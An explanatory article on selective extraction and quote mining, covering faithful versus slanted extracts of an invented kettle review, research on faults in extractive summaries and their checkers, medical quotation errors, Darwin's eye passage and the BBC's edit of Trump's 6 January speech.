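# Selective extraction: how a document can be made to appear to say what a reader wants, and how this can be misused

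## What is selective extraction, and how does it differ from a faithful summary?

Selective extraction means choosing words, sentences or passages from a source because they support a conclusion picked in advance. Every word comes from the source, but the reader may come away with a belief that the source as a whole does not support. People have long done this by hand in film advertisements, legal briefs and political speeches, and software can do it too.

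An invented review of an electric kettle, called the sample review from here on, gives something to cut:

> I bought this kettle in March. It boils a litre in two minutes and looks beautiful. For the first month I would have recommended it to anyone. Then the lid hinge cracked, and the company took five weeks to replace it. The new lid has worked perfectly since. The handle still gets too hot to hold without a cloth. It is good value for a fast kettle, but I would not buy one for my parents.

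Here are three extracts from it. They use only the reviewer's words, in the reviewer's order, with a few capitals and full stops adjusted.

- Favourable: "It boils a litre in two minutes and looks beautiful. It is good value for a fast kettle."
- Hostile: "The lid hinge cracked, and the company took five weeks to replace it. The handle still gets too hot to hold without a cloth. I would not buy one for my parents."
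- Faithful: "It boils a litre in two minutes. The lid hinge cracked. The new lid has worked perfectly. The handle still gets too hot to hold without a cloth. It is good value for a fast kettle, but I would not buy one for my parents."

A shopper who saw only the favourable extract would have no reason to hesitate, while one who saw only the hostile extract would probably look elsewhere. Both extracts contain only statements the reviewer made. The faithful extract also leaves things out (the five-week wait, the kettle's looks), but its reader would know roughly what the reviewer thinks.

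An extract can be both selective and faithful, because selective extraction describes how someone chose the words, while faithfulness describes the result. A person who set out to show that the kettle is "fast, with faults" might produce something very like the faithful extract of the sample review. An extract can also mislead when nobody had a conclusion in mind. For example, a program that kept only the first three sentences would stop at "I would have recommended it to anyone".

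### Kinds of summary

An extractive summary contains only words or sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summary puts the source into new words, for example "A quick, fairly priced kettle with a hot handle and a lid that failed once." Roush (2020), in *CX DB8*, compared the two to a highlighter and a pen.

Either sort can be generic or query-focused. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) defines a generic summary as an overview of the document and a query-focused summary as one that serves a particular user's need. The user supplies a question, a claim or a role, which guides what the summary includes. For the question "Would this suit someone with weak hands?", the useful parts of the sample review are the words about the handle and the parents. For the claim "This kettle is a bad buy", the hostile extract is about the strongest support to be found in the review.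 Choosing text to fit the claim is selective extraction, because the claim settles the answer beforehand, while the question leaves it open.

### Why exact wording does not make a summary faithful

Researchers who check summaries often start from entailment, which means that a statement must be true if the source text is true. In practice they use a looser definition. Under the guidelines in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true.

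Entailment runs in one direction, so checking whether a source entails its summary can catch additions and contradictions but will miss omissions. The sample review entails "The lid hinge cracked", for example, but that sentence does not entail the review. One prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) shows the usual procedure. It gives a model the full source and a single summary sentence, and asks whether the source directly supports every factual claim in that sentence. The two sentences of the favourable extract and the three of the hostile one would all pass.

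Much of the technical literature defines faithfulness just as narrowly, as the absence of anything that the source does not support. That definition suited researchers who were trying to detect invented content. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and sometimes made up names and events. Their annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of them. But the definition gives an odd result for copied text. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), a paper on hospital discharge summaries, lists as a drawback that any sentences lifted from the source are "always faithful by definition".

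Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, tested that assumption by having people check 1,600 extracts for a broader set of faults. Sixteen programs had made the extracts from 100 news articles. About 30% of the extracts had at least one fault. Most of the faults were broken links between sentences, such as a pronoun without the noun it referred to. A further 4.9% of extracts had sound links but were still misleading, for instance because the choice of content was biased. These were ordinary summarising programs, not designed to support a thesis, so the figure doesn't show how misleading a motivated person's extracts could be.

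The narrow definition doesn't help identify selective extraction, because nearly every selective extract meets it. In the wider sense, a faithful summary leaves its reader with the same main beliefs about the source as reading the whole would. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality". A faithful summary of the sample review therefore gives the kettle's boiling time as two minutes, as the review does, even if the kettle really takes four.

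Faithfulness does not require exact wording either. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (eCFR, 2023) allow an advertiser to paraphrase a customer, provided that the advertisement does not present the paraphrase as a quotation. The advertiser may not distort the customer's opinion by rewording it or taking it out of context. The favourable extract would fail the requirement about context even if it were quoted accurately.

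### Measuring faithfulness by decisions

Beliefs are hard to observe, so several researchers have looked at decisions instead. *Automatic summarising* gives the example of librarians who buy books based on summarised reviews. The summaries are good if the librarians buy the same books they would have bought after reading the full reviews.

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, turned a similar idea into a program. They trained a model to predict a restaurant's later rating from its first ten reviews, then picked sentences from which the model would make nearly the same prediction as from the full text, a property they called decision faithfulness. Decision faithfulness alone is too weak, because one lukewarm sentence can produce the same middling score as a page of praise and complaint. Hsu and Tan therefore also asked that the chosen sentences, scored one at a time, cover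 the same spread from bad to good as the sentences of the full text. In the sample review, for example, the last sentence gives a fair verdict, but someone who reads only that sentence will not learn about the handle.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, applied the decision test to company reports. They gave a model either a full document or a shortened version and recorded how much probability it put on three judgements of the company: bearish, neutral or bullish. Then they compared the two sets of probabilities in two ways. A "flip" is a change in the most likely judgement. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

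d = ½ Σ |p(short) − p(full)|

Some invented numbers for the kettle show why both are useful. Suppose readers of the whole sample review split 50% buy, 20% unsure and 30% avoid, and readers of the favourable extract split 85%, 10% and 5%. The differences are 35, 10 and 25 points, so the distance is 35 points, or 0.35. "Buy" leads in both groups, so there is no flip, although many readers have changed their minds.

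When a model judged 300 management discussions from quarterly filings, 31.5% of its judgements changed if it read a short summary, produced by a plain request, instead of the full document. Only 7.0% changed when it reread the full document, which reflects the model's own inconsistency. The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the context that qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored the missing context, 37% of the changed judgements reverted, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts.

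Lee and colleagues also tried two programs that shorten a text only by deleting words. Although every remaining word came from the filing, these programs did worse, flipping 43% and 50% of judgements at about the same length. Some of these flips may have happened because a text with 96% of its words missing is hard to follow. The judges were language models, so the rates may differ for human investors.

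### Where the idea entered software

Programs that tailor a summary to a query have existed since at least the 1990s. Roush's contribution was to state openly that this tailoring could serve a thesis. CX_DB8 is a free tool for American competitive debate, where students argue from "cards". A card consists of a claim and the cited source text, with the words that support the claim underlined or highlighted. Many debaters spend hundreds of hours preparing such evidence. The user of CX_DB8 types in a claim, and the program marks the words whose surrounding text is closest to the claim in meaning.

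Roush contrasted this with earlier extractive systems, which aim for "faithful" summaries (Roush's quotation marks) and usually pick the sentences most similar to the document as a whole. Roush observed that documents can sometimes be "summarized to say" whatever a reader wants.

The remark is a candid observation from a tool-builder, but Roush qualified it with "sometimes" and gave examples without counting how often it holds. Later in the same paper, Roush conceded that steering a summary is difficult in practice because the program rates "I love ice cream" and "I hate ice cream" as very similar.

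Similarity to the whole document is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because it favours whatever the document spends most of its words on. If a review praised a kettle's speed for nine paragraphs and mentioned an electric shock in one line, a summary made of its most typical sentences would probably leave out the shock.

### Legitimate uses of one-sided extracts

Most people who want part of a document have an honest reason. The most common is search. In *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval* (1998), Tombros and Sanderson gave 20 participants lists of newspaper articles and five minutes per query to mark the relevant ones. Half the participants saw each article's title and first few sentences. The other half saw sentences chosen partly because they contained words from the query, and they worked faster and more accurately. Everyone could open the full article.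 Roush reports that one user tried CX_DB8 on medical papers to look for experimental cancer treatments for their family.

Selective extraction is also useful for answering narrow questions. *Query-Focused Extractive Summarization for Sentiment Explanation* (Moubtahij, Ratté and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for firms that already know whether their clients are pleased or unhappy and need to find out why. The user specifies the feeling, and the system pulls out sentences that account for it. Moubtahij and colleagues preferred copied sentences to rewritten ones partly because a reader can trace them to the source. The hostile extract of the sample review would mislead a shopper, but it is what the kettle's designers ought to read.

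In advocacy, debaters argue the side they are given, and lawyers argue for their clients. Under the professional rules in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Advocate*, a lawyer in a contested case need not present an impartial account of the law, but must not mislead the court with statements or evidence the lawyer knows to be false. The comment containing this standard also appears in the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018), the national template for such rules.

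### What separates these uses from deception

The difference lies in what the selector tells the reader about the selection, and in whether the reader can see the rest.

The favourable extract is honest when it appears under the heading "What this buyer liked" with a link to the full review. The same 18 words are deceptive when printed on the box as "a customer's verdict", because the shopper takes them for the reviewer's whole opinion and cannot check. The FTC gives a similar example, in which a producer quotes a critic's review in a film advertisement. Readers will take the excerpt as the critic's own opinion, so the advertisement is deceptive if the excerpt does not fairly reflect the substance of the review.

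Meeting only one of the conditions protects the reader only partly. A shopper who knows that a leaflet contains only praise can discount the praise, but still will not learn about the hot handle. If the full review is available but the extract looks complete, the shopper may never look it up.

Competitive debate meets both conditions by rule. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) allows debaters to skip words when they read a source aloud, but they must mark which parts they read and keep the skipped text on the page, where opponents and judges can examine it. They may not replace omitted text with their own ellipsis. Deleting words in a way that significantly alters the author's conclusion, such as removing a "not", counts as distortion.

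Under the Nebraska rules, an advocate is ordinarily responsible for presenting only one side of a matter because courts rely on the opposing party to present the other. In a hearing without the other party, such as an application for an urgent temporary restraining order, the lawyer must tell the judge every material fact he or she knows that the judge needs to make an informed decision, including facts that hurt the client.

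## How can a source's exact words mislead?

Leaving words out of a source can change what the remaining words mean. Removing whole sentences can break the links among those that remain, and removing words from within a sentence can also change what that sentence asserts.

### Cuts between sentences

The most common error in rewritten summaries is a wrong name or verb. A copied sentence cannot contain that error, so Zhang and colleagues looked for faults that arise when copied sentences are combined. They assumed that people read an extract as a continuous passage, with its sentences in their original order, and defined five faults.

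Their main example is a CNN article about Mount Everest. According to the article, most climbers who attempt the mountain fail to reach the top but leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, so a team from the Indian army plans to carry some of it down. The article later reports that more than 200 people have died trying to climb the peak and that other groups have already tried to clean it up.

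Coreference is the link between an expression such as "she", "that" or "the company" and the thing it refers to. Coreference is incorrect when the expression refers to something different in the extract than in the source. For example, one program kept a sentence about climbers failing to reach the top, dropped the two short sentences about rubbish, and continued with "That's why an experienced climbing group" plans to collect waste. "That" referred to the rubbish in the article but refers to the climbers' failure in the extract, so the army group seems to be going up because other people did not reach the summit.

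In incomplete coreference, the extract contains nothing that the expression could refer to, or more than one thing. Another Everest extract opens with "That's why" but leaves out the reason. A different CNN article reported that the California Public Utilities Commission had imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on Pacific Gas & Electric. A program put the sentence about the penalty next to one that begins "According to its website", so "its" could refer to the regulator or the company.

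Discourse here means the connections between statements, which words like "but", "so" and "meanwhile" often signal. Incorrect discourse is a false connection. One Everest extract joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", a phrase from a later sentence about earlier clean-up efforts. A reader would conclude that 200 people died collecting rubbish. The program that produced this extract could select parts of sentences, but whole sentences can also connect falsely. The sample review includes the sentences "I bought this kettle in March." and "The new lid has worked perfectly since." Placed side by side, they suggest that the new lid has worked since March rather than since the repair.

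In incomplete discourse, a linking word or a fragment appears without the statement it needs. One Everest extract begins "But they do leave their trash", so the reader cannot tell what the "but" contrasts with. An extract may also cut off the end of a sentence. An article about a Texas family's newborn quintuplets mentioned early reports that the girls were the first all-female quintuplets born in the US. The extract stopped before the words about the US, so a national record looks like a world record. It also left out the phrase "Early news reports said" and CNN's correction that a San Antonio couple had quintuplet girls in 1959.

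The last category, other misleading information, covers extracts that leave a wrong impression in any other way, such as those whose mood differs sharply from the source's or those that lead readers to expect a different outcome. For example, an extract from an article about a steak-eating contest introduces teams of "hulking football players and pro wrestlers", then says that the contest "wasn't even close" and mentions more than 13 pounds of steak. Most readers would assume that the big men won, but the winner was Molly Schuyler, a 124-pound mother of four who does not appear in the extract. This category is the closest to selective extraction because the choice of content is what misleads readers. It includes the favourable extract of the sample review.

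### How often the faults occur

Zhang and colleagues took their 100 articles from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail news. Four annotators, two co-authors and two computer science undergraduates, spent about three months labelling the 1,600 extracts. Two people judged each summary separately, then discussed their disagreements about coreference and discourse until they agreed. Whether a summary misleads in some other way is more a matter of opinion, so the annotators could keep differing views on that, and the final count includes only summaries that both had marked.

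| Fault | Summaries | Share of 1,600 | Does the source entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 63 | 3.9% | No |
| Incomplete coreference | 247 | 15.4% | Usually |
| Incorrect discourse | 18 | 1.1% | No |
| Incomplete discourse | 171 | 10.7% | Usually |
| Other misleading information | 79 | 4.9% | Yes |
| At least one fault | 484 | 30.3% | |

The five counts add up to more than 484 because some summaries had several faults. The count of misleading summaries would rise from 79 to 149 if it included every summary that at least one annotator marked as misleading.

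Copying still prevents many errors. Only about 5% of these summaries contained something that the source did not entail, compared with about 30% in an earlier study of rewritten summaries from the same news collection.

Zhang and colleagues scored each system by how many of the five fault types its summaries contained on average. A system that copies the first three sentences of an article did best, with 0.05, because the opening of a news story is usually coherent. The worst were two "oracles", which use a reference summary of the article to choose the text that shares the most wording with it. The oracle that picked whole sentences averaged 0.63, and the one that could pick parts of sentences averaged 1.04. The whole-sentence oracle often took its material from the middle of an article, where sentences depend heavily on what comes before them.

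Of the methods in the study, the oracles most resemble a person who has picked a conclusion in advance. They searched the article for words that matched an honest summary, yet produced more faults than any other method. Someone searching for words to match a slanted claim would probably break just as many links and have less reason to repair them.

All 16 systems date from before 2023, so the rates may differ for newer ones. They may also differ for other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues found nine coreference and discourse faults in 23 oracle summaries of medical research papers.

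### Why entailment checks miss most of these faults

A check for entailment should catch incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse, since nothing in the Everest article supports the claim that 200 people died cleaning up. But those two faults make up only 81 of the 578 labels in the table (14%), and the other faults usually pass the check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a source that reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The extract "He eats an apple" is true if "he" is John, so by the formal definition the source entails it. But a reader who takes "he" to be Jack forms a false belief.

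Automatic checkers also miss many of the remaining 14%, because they examine pieces of text too small to show the fault. One checker, FactCC, learned from examples in which every unaltered source sentence counted as faithful. Another, DAE, examines grammatical links between words within a sentence. DAE gave the oracle that cut inside sentences an average error score of 0.00, although people found more faults in that system's output than in any other's. Across all 1,600 summaries, the correlation with human judgement was 0.05 for DAE and 0.11 for FactCC, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

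These blind spots affect claims about newer systems. In *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation*, Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023) had ChatGPT pick out important sentences and then write a summary guided by them. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the summaries' FactCC score rose from about 6 to 52 out of 100. Some of that gain probably reflects better accuracy, because a model given key sentences is less likely to invent details. But a checker trained to treat source sentences as accurate will also give a summary a higher score for staying close to their wording.

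Automatic summaries of hospital stays have had the same problem. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) had experts examine summaries that consisted largely of copied text. The experts found incorrect claims and critical omissions that existing measures had missed, so Adams trained a checker whose scores depended less on how much a summary copied.

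Human checkers also miss problems, sometimes because of their instructions. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence counts as factually consistent even if it omits some or all of the specific details. People can also be lenient about outright errors. Under the usual rule, a single unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. In 16 of 20 comparisons, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst one. In one dataset, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed. A reviewer then checked 28 of the disputed sentences and found 22 unsupported. Checkers could likewise accept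 a false splice among several accurate sentences.

### A checker designed for copied text

Zhang and colleagues built their own measure, ExtEval, which adds together the scores from four tests:

- For incorrect coreference, software groups the expressions that refer to the same thing, once in the article and once in the extract. An expression that lands in different groups scores 1.
- For incomplete coreference, ExtEval looks at the first expression in each of the extract's groups. The score is 1 if that expression is a pronoun or a phrase like "the man" and the article had introduced the person or thing earlier.
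- For discourse, it searches for sentence fragments and for linking words from a short list, such as "but", "however" and "meanwhile". The score is 1 if the neighbouring text they need is missing. This test cannot distinguish incorrect discourse from incomplete discourse.
- For sentiment, a program rates how positive each sentence is. The score is the absolute difference between the extract's average and the article's average, and lies between 0 and 1.

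ExtEval's total correlated at 0.54 with the number of fault types that people found. The best of five older measures, BERTScore, which compares texts by closeness of meaning, reached 0.37. ExtEval was most useful for detecting missing context, where its discourse test correlated at 0.61 with incomplete discourse. Of its 32 warnings of incorrect coreference, 28 were right, but it caught fewer than half of the cases. On separate expert ratings of four extractive systems, ExtEval's correlation was only 0.10. Those experts rated factual consistency instead of the five faults, but the drop suggests caution about using ExtEval elsewhere.

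It is weakest at detecting other misleading information, the fault that matters most for selective extraction. The sentiment test's correlation with the annotators' labels for that fault was only 0.14, and no other measure did better.

Some invented scores for the sample review show one reason. Suppose a program rates the review's seven sentences 0.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 is the most positive. The average is 0.5. If the favourable extract averages 0.9 and the hostile one 0.1, each differs from the review by 0.4, and the test detects the bias. But an extract made of the sentence about the kettle's speed and looks (0.9) and the sentence about the cracked hinge (0.1) averages 0.5. The test then detects no bias, although the extract omits the hot handle and the successful repair.

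ExtEval would also penalise some good extracts. The favourable and faithful extracts of the sample review both open with "It", which refers to "this kettle" earlier in the review. Both would fail the test for incomplete coreference, even though shoppers reading them on the product page would know what "It" meant.

### Later tests on language models

Language models now do much of this work. Zhang, Liu and Zhang used ChatGPT to pick sentences, but they assumed copied sentences were faithful and had nobody check them, so they didn't count the five faults. They found that ChatGPT chose early sentences more often than an oracle did. Choosing early sentences may keep more links intact, since the first three sentences did well in the older study, but it would miss whatever an author leaves until the end, such as the kettle reviewer's verdict.

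A model asked to quote a source may not copy it exactly. *RA-MTR* (2025) describes tests in which models had to find a quotation that suited a given passage. When Llama 3 had to quote from a poem by George Herbert, it returned a quotation containing "Sweet dewdrops", which came from the user's passage, not the poem.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured whether claims had lost context separately from whether the source supported them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn answers from Microsoft Copilot into short claims for fact-checking, by four methods. The claims were reworded, so the results do not apply directly to copied text. In one example, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" follows from that, but a fact-checker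 might find Smith opposing healthcare regulation and mark the claim false.

To detect such cases, Metropolitansky and Larson had the model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. They searched the web for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. Depending on the method, 89% to 99% of the short claims passed the entailment test, but only 78% to 81% passed the context test. Adding the context changed the verdict in roughly one case in eight. In most of the other failures, the evidence for the short claim did not support the fuller one. For example, a source might describe Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller as the architect of certain immigration policies. A page about a John Miller who designs buildings could then support the shortened claim "Miller has been described as an architect."

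Models can also be misled by missing context when they are the readers. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave models true passages about the wrong person, time or place. On questions the models had answered correctly without help, these passages led them to switch to a particular wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, compared with 75.4% for false passages. Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the effect of the true but irrelevant text, but the false text still misled the models 21.0% of the time.

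Newer checkers look for errors in how sentences connect. *FineSurE* (2024), for example, instructs a language model to look for pronouns with wrong or missing antecedents and for faulty connections between statements. But it also instructs the model to find the exact quotation that confirms each sentence, and a sentence copied from the source always has a matching quotation.

Other programs edit a sentence so that it can stand alone. *DnDScore* (2024) lists four kinds of edit from earlier work: replacing pronouns with names, removing linking words, and two ways of adding missing background. Removing a linking word can hide the fact that context is missing. For example, "They do leave their trash" reads more smoothly without its "But", though the reader still does not learn who "they" are or that most of them failed to reach the summit.

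An exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out background. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about the actor Eileen Davidson, who began playing a character in 1982 and left in 1988. The paper's program found that the sentence left out who the character was and that Davidson returned in 1999. Without the second fact, a reader would think she had left for good.

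### Cuts inside a sentence

Deleting words from a sentence often leaves a weaker statement that is still true. For example, "I bought this kettle in March" entails "I bought this kettle". But when the sentence contains a "not", deleting words can leave a stronger statement that may be false. "I would not buy one for my parents" does not entail "I would not buy one", because the reviewer might buy one for a friend. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) describes a program based on such effects, which breaks the difference between two texts into single edits, works out how each edit changes the meaning given the words around it, and combines the results.

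The sample review gives an example of each main way a cut can mislead. The right-hand column uses only the reviewer's words, in their original order.

| What the cut removes | The review | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| A negation | "I would not buy one for my parents" | "I would buy one for my parents" |
| A hedge | "It is good value for a fast kettle" | "It is good value" |
| A condition | "The handle still gets too hot to hold without a cloth" | "The handle still gets too hot to hold" |
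| An attribution | "For the first month I would have recommended it to anyone" | "Recommended to anyone" |
| Everything between two distant phrases | "I bought this kettle in March. […] I would not buy one for my parents" | "I bought this kettle for my parents" |

Anyone who compared the texts would immediately reject the missing "not" and the invented purchase, but the smaller cuts are easier to miss. Many people would accept "It is good value" as a fair shortening, although the reviewer compared the kettle only with other fast ones. "Recommended to anyone" leaves out who made the recommendation and that the reviewer has since withdrawn it.

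Programmers met these problems when they wrote software to shorten sentences. Clarke and Lapata (2008), in *Global Inference for Sentence Compression*, describe programs that give every word a value δ, which is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. A program looks for the set of values with the highest total score, subject to rules about grammar and meaning. One rule protects negation by tying "not" to the word it modifies:

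δ(not) = δ(modified word)

Without that rule, a program could turn "troubled youth who don't have fathers" into youth who "do have fathers".

Conditions and attributions get less protection. A program may delete a whole "if" clause unless it contains a personal pronoun, which the rules always keep. If the program keeps any part of the clause, it must also keep the "if". For example, the rules would allow "He will resign if the vote fails" to become "He will resign", which turns a threat into an announcement. One of the scoring methods makes this cut less likely because it gives more weight to clauses deeper in the sentence. In "Mr Field has said he will resign if he is not reselected", the condition gets full weight, "he will resign" gets three-quarters, and "Mr Field has said" gets less. The attribution is therefore more likely to be cut, which would turn Field's own statement into a plain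 prediction. The rules also delete anything in brackets, where writers often put caveats.

People with no case to argue make similar cuts. Clarke and Lapata asked annotators to shorten sentences by deleting words while keeping the most important information. One sentence described a plan to "give councils some control over the future growth of second homes". The annotator's version gave them "control over the growth of homes". Removing just "some", "future" and "second" made the councils' power seem to cover every home.

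The two oracles in the study by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of cutting, because both were designed to match the same reference summaries. The one that could cut inside sentences, which produced the extract about the 200 climbers, had about 65% more fault types per summary than the one that kept sentences whole, even though it followed additional rules about which fragments depend on which others.

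## How often do people quote sources misleadingly, and with what results?

Researchers have been checking medical papers against their cited sources since the 1980s, so there are figures for how often people misreport sources in medicine. But the best-known examples from religion and politics are single cases. In all three fields, it helps to ask separately whether the quoted words were genuine, whether their meaning changed, and whether anyone meant to mislead.

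### Errors in medical papers

In this research, a "quotation" is any statement that a paper attributes to a source, even a paraphrase, and a quotation error is one that misrepresents the source. To find errors, researchers usually take a random sample of references from a journal, read the cited sources and compare them with the statements.

A major error is a statement that the source does not support at all. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, give the example of a 1985 study which claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span. The sources it cited never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error gets a detail wrong without contradicting the claim. For example, one paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many researchers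 also count secondary quotations, in which a paper cites a review article for a finding that the review took from somewhere else.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had an error, including 11.9% with a major one. In their 2025 update, which covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, they estimated 16.9% and 8.0%. Nearly all of the drop comes from a change in how the errors are counted, so it is little evidence that medical writers have become more careful.

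The 2015 analysis mostly divided the number of errors by the number of references, although papers often cite the same reference more than once. Suppose a paper has 50 references, cites them 78 times in total and makes 13 errors. Its error rate is 26% per reference but 17% per quotation. The update divided by the number of quotations instead. Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the original 28 studies in the same way and got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and got 14.5% for original research articles. The update found no improvement in the error rate over four decades.

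The correction may go too far. Twenty-two of the 46 studies did not report how many quotations they had checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number from the average in other studies. The error rate in those 22 studies was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. Baethge and Jergas think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high, partly because many studies recorded only the first error in each quotation. The figures for major errors are probably more reliable, because in one study that Jergas and Baethge examined, agreement between checkers on minor errors was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

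Some papers are misquoted much more often than average. Of 150 references to one article on hand surgery, 53 contained a major error and 23 a minor one. Jergas and Baethge left studies of references to a single article out of their main estimate, because researchers may have picked those articles after noticing that people misquoted them.

Baethge and Jergas found little firm evidence on how quotation errors affect science. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the message of the paper that contained them, 74% were of intermediate importance, and 5% were negligible.

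The counts don't show intent either. Baethge and Jergas, who are medical editors, point out that authors misread sources, work under time pressure and forget to update references when they revise a manuscript. The counts also don't measure selective extraction, since a statement can match its source and still leave out the findings that qualify it.

### How citations can make a claim look settled

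Writers can also select among sources, citing papers that support a claim and leaving out those that don't. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one claim through 242 medical papers. The claim was that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscles.

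Greenberg mapped which papers cited which and described three distortions:

- Citation bias means neglecting papers whose findings weaken or contradict the claim.
- Amplification means that papers with no new data on the claim repeat it and cite earlier papers, so support seems to grow when the evidence has not.
- Invention includes turning a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. For example, one paper might suggest that a protein could damage muscle, a second might cite it as having reported damage, and a third might cite the second for the "known" damage.

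The most authoritative papers in the network included four from a single laboratory. Two of those used the same data but did not cite each other, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) noted in a post about the study. A reader who took them for independent findings would have counted the same evidence twice. (The post itself contains a quotation error: it gives the patients as people with Alzheimer's disease.)

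Greenberg also found the same distortions in text from grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, which he obtained through freedom of information requests. Applicants sometimes used these distortions to justify their requests for funding.

A biased pattern of citation shows how a claim gained authority, but not whether the claim is false or whether anyone meant to mislead. An author who cites only supportive papers may quote each one correctly and may not know about the others. Even an author who knows about them can leave them out by accident. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on how researchers' minds mislead them, gives an example from the lecturer's own talks. The lecturer used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. A fourth study, published in 2005, found very different results. The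 lecturer knew those findings well and had worked with the people who produced them, but failed to mention the study in talks for a year or two, and noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

### Darwin's passage on the eye

Contextomy, or quote mining, is the practice of quoting words accurately but leaving out context that changes their meaning. A famous example comes from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which argued that species evolve by natural selection. Opponents of evolution have often quoted Darwin's remark that the idea of natural selection forming the eye "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree".

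Darwin did write those words, but his next sentence begins "Yet reason tells me". He then argues that the difficulty is hardly real if eyes exist in a series from very simple to complex, each step is useful to its owner, and offspring inherit small variations. The book then describes simpler eyes, down to an optic nerve merely coated with pigment.

Darwin stated an objection in order to answer it. Quoted without the answer, the objection reads as an admission that his theory fails. The word "seems" in the quotation hints that a reply follows, but a reader who does not expect one could easily miss the hint. Writers who present the opposing case fairly are especially easy to misquote in this way, because they give their opponents strong sentences to use.

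Darwin did find the eye troubling, as someone who uses the quotation could point out. In an 1860 letter to the botanist Asa Gray, he wrote that the eye "to this day gives me a cold shudder", but he added in the same sentence that, given the known gradations, his reason told him he ought to conquer the shudder. The quotation and the letter are both fair evidence that Darwin felt the difficulty, but neither shows that he thought it fatal to his theory.

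Whether a misleading quotation is intentional depends on where the person quoting found it. Someone who copied the remark from Darwin's book had the reply in front of them, but someone who copied it from a pamphlet may never have seen the reply, just as a medical author who relies on a review may never have seen the original study.

### The BBC's edit of Donald Trump's speech

On 28 October 2024, eight days before the US presidential election, the BBC broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, an hour-long edition of its current-affairs series *Panorama*. The independent company October Films produced it, informitv (2025) reported. About three minutes of the programme dealt with 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Those minutes included 12 seconds of the speech Trump gave that day, which lasted more than 70 minutes.

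Viewers heard Trump say that the crowd would walk to the Capitol, that he would be there with them, and that "we fight like hell". He said all of those things, but "we fight like hell" came about 54 minutes after the rest, according to the BBC's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026).

The table lists the relevant parts of the speech in the order Trump spoke them, based on excerpts published by the fact-checker PolitiFact and the broadcaster VOA. The last column shows a quotation from a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee, whose criticism of the programme later became public.

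| Trump's speech | Place in *Panorama*'s version | Place in Prescott's version |
|---|---|---|
| He will "be there with you" | Second | Second |
| "We're going to walk down to the Capitol" | First | First |
| They will "cheer on" members of Congress, though some not so much | Omitted | Omitted |
| "You'll never take back our country with weakness" | Omitted | Omitted |
| The crowd will march "peacefully and patriotically" | Omitted | Third |
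| "We fight like hell" (about 54 minutes later) | Third | Omitted |

Trump did speak the words in the programme. He told reporters in March 2026 that artificial intelligence had generated them, but Sanders (2026), in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*, pointed out that this is false. In his own legal complaint, Trump does not dispute that he spoke them.

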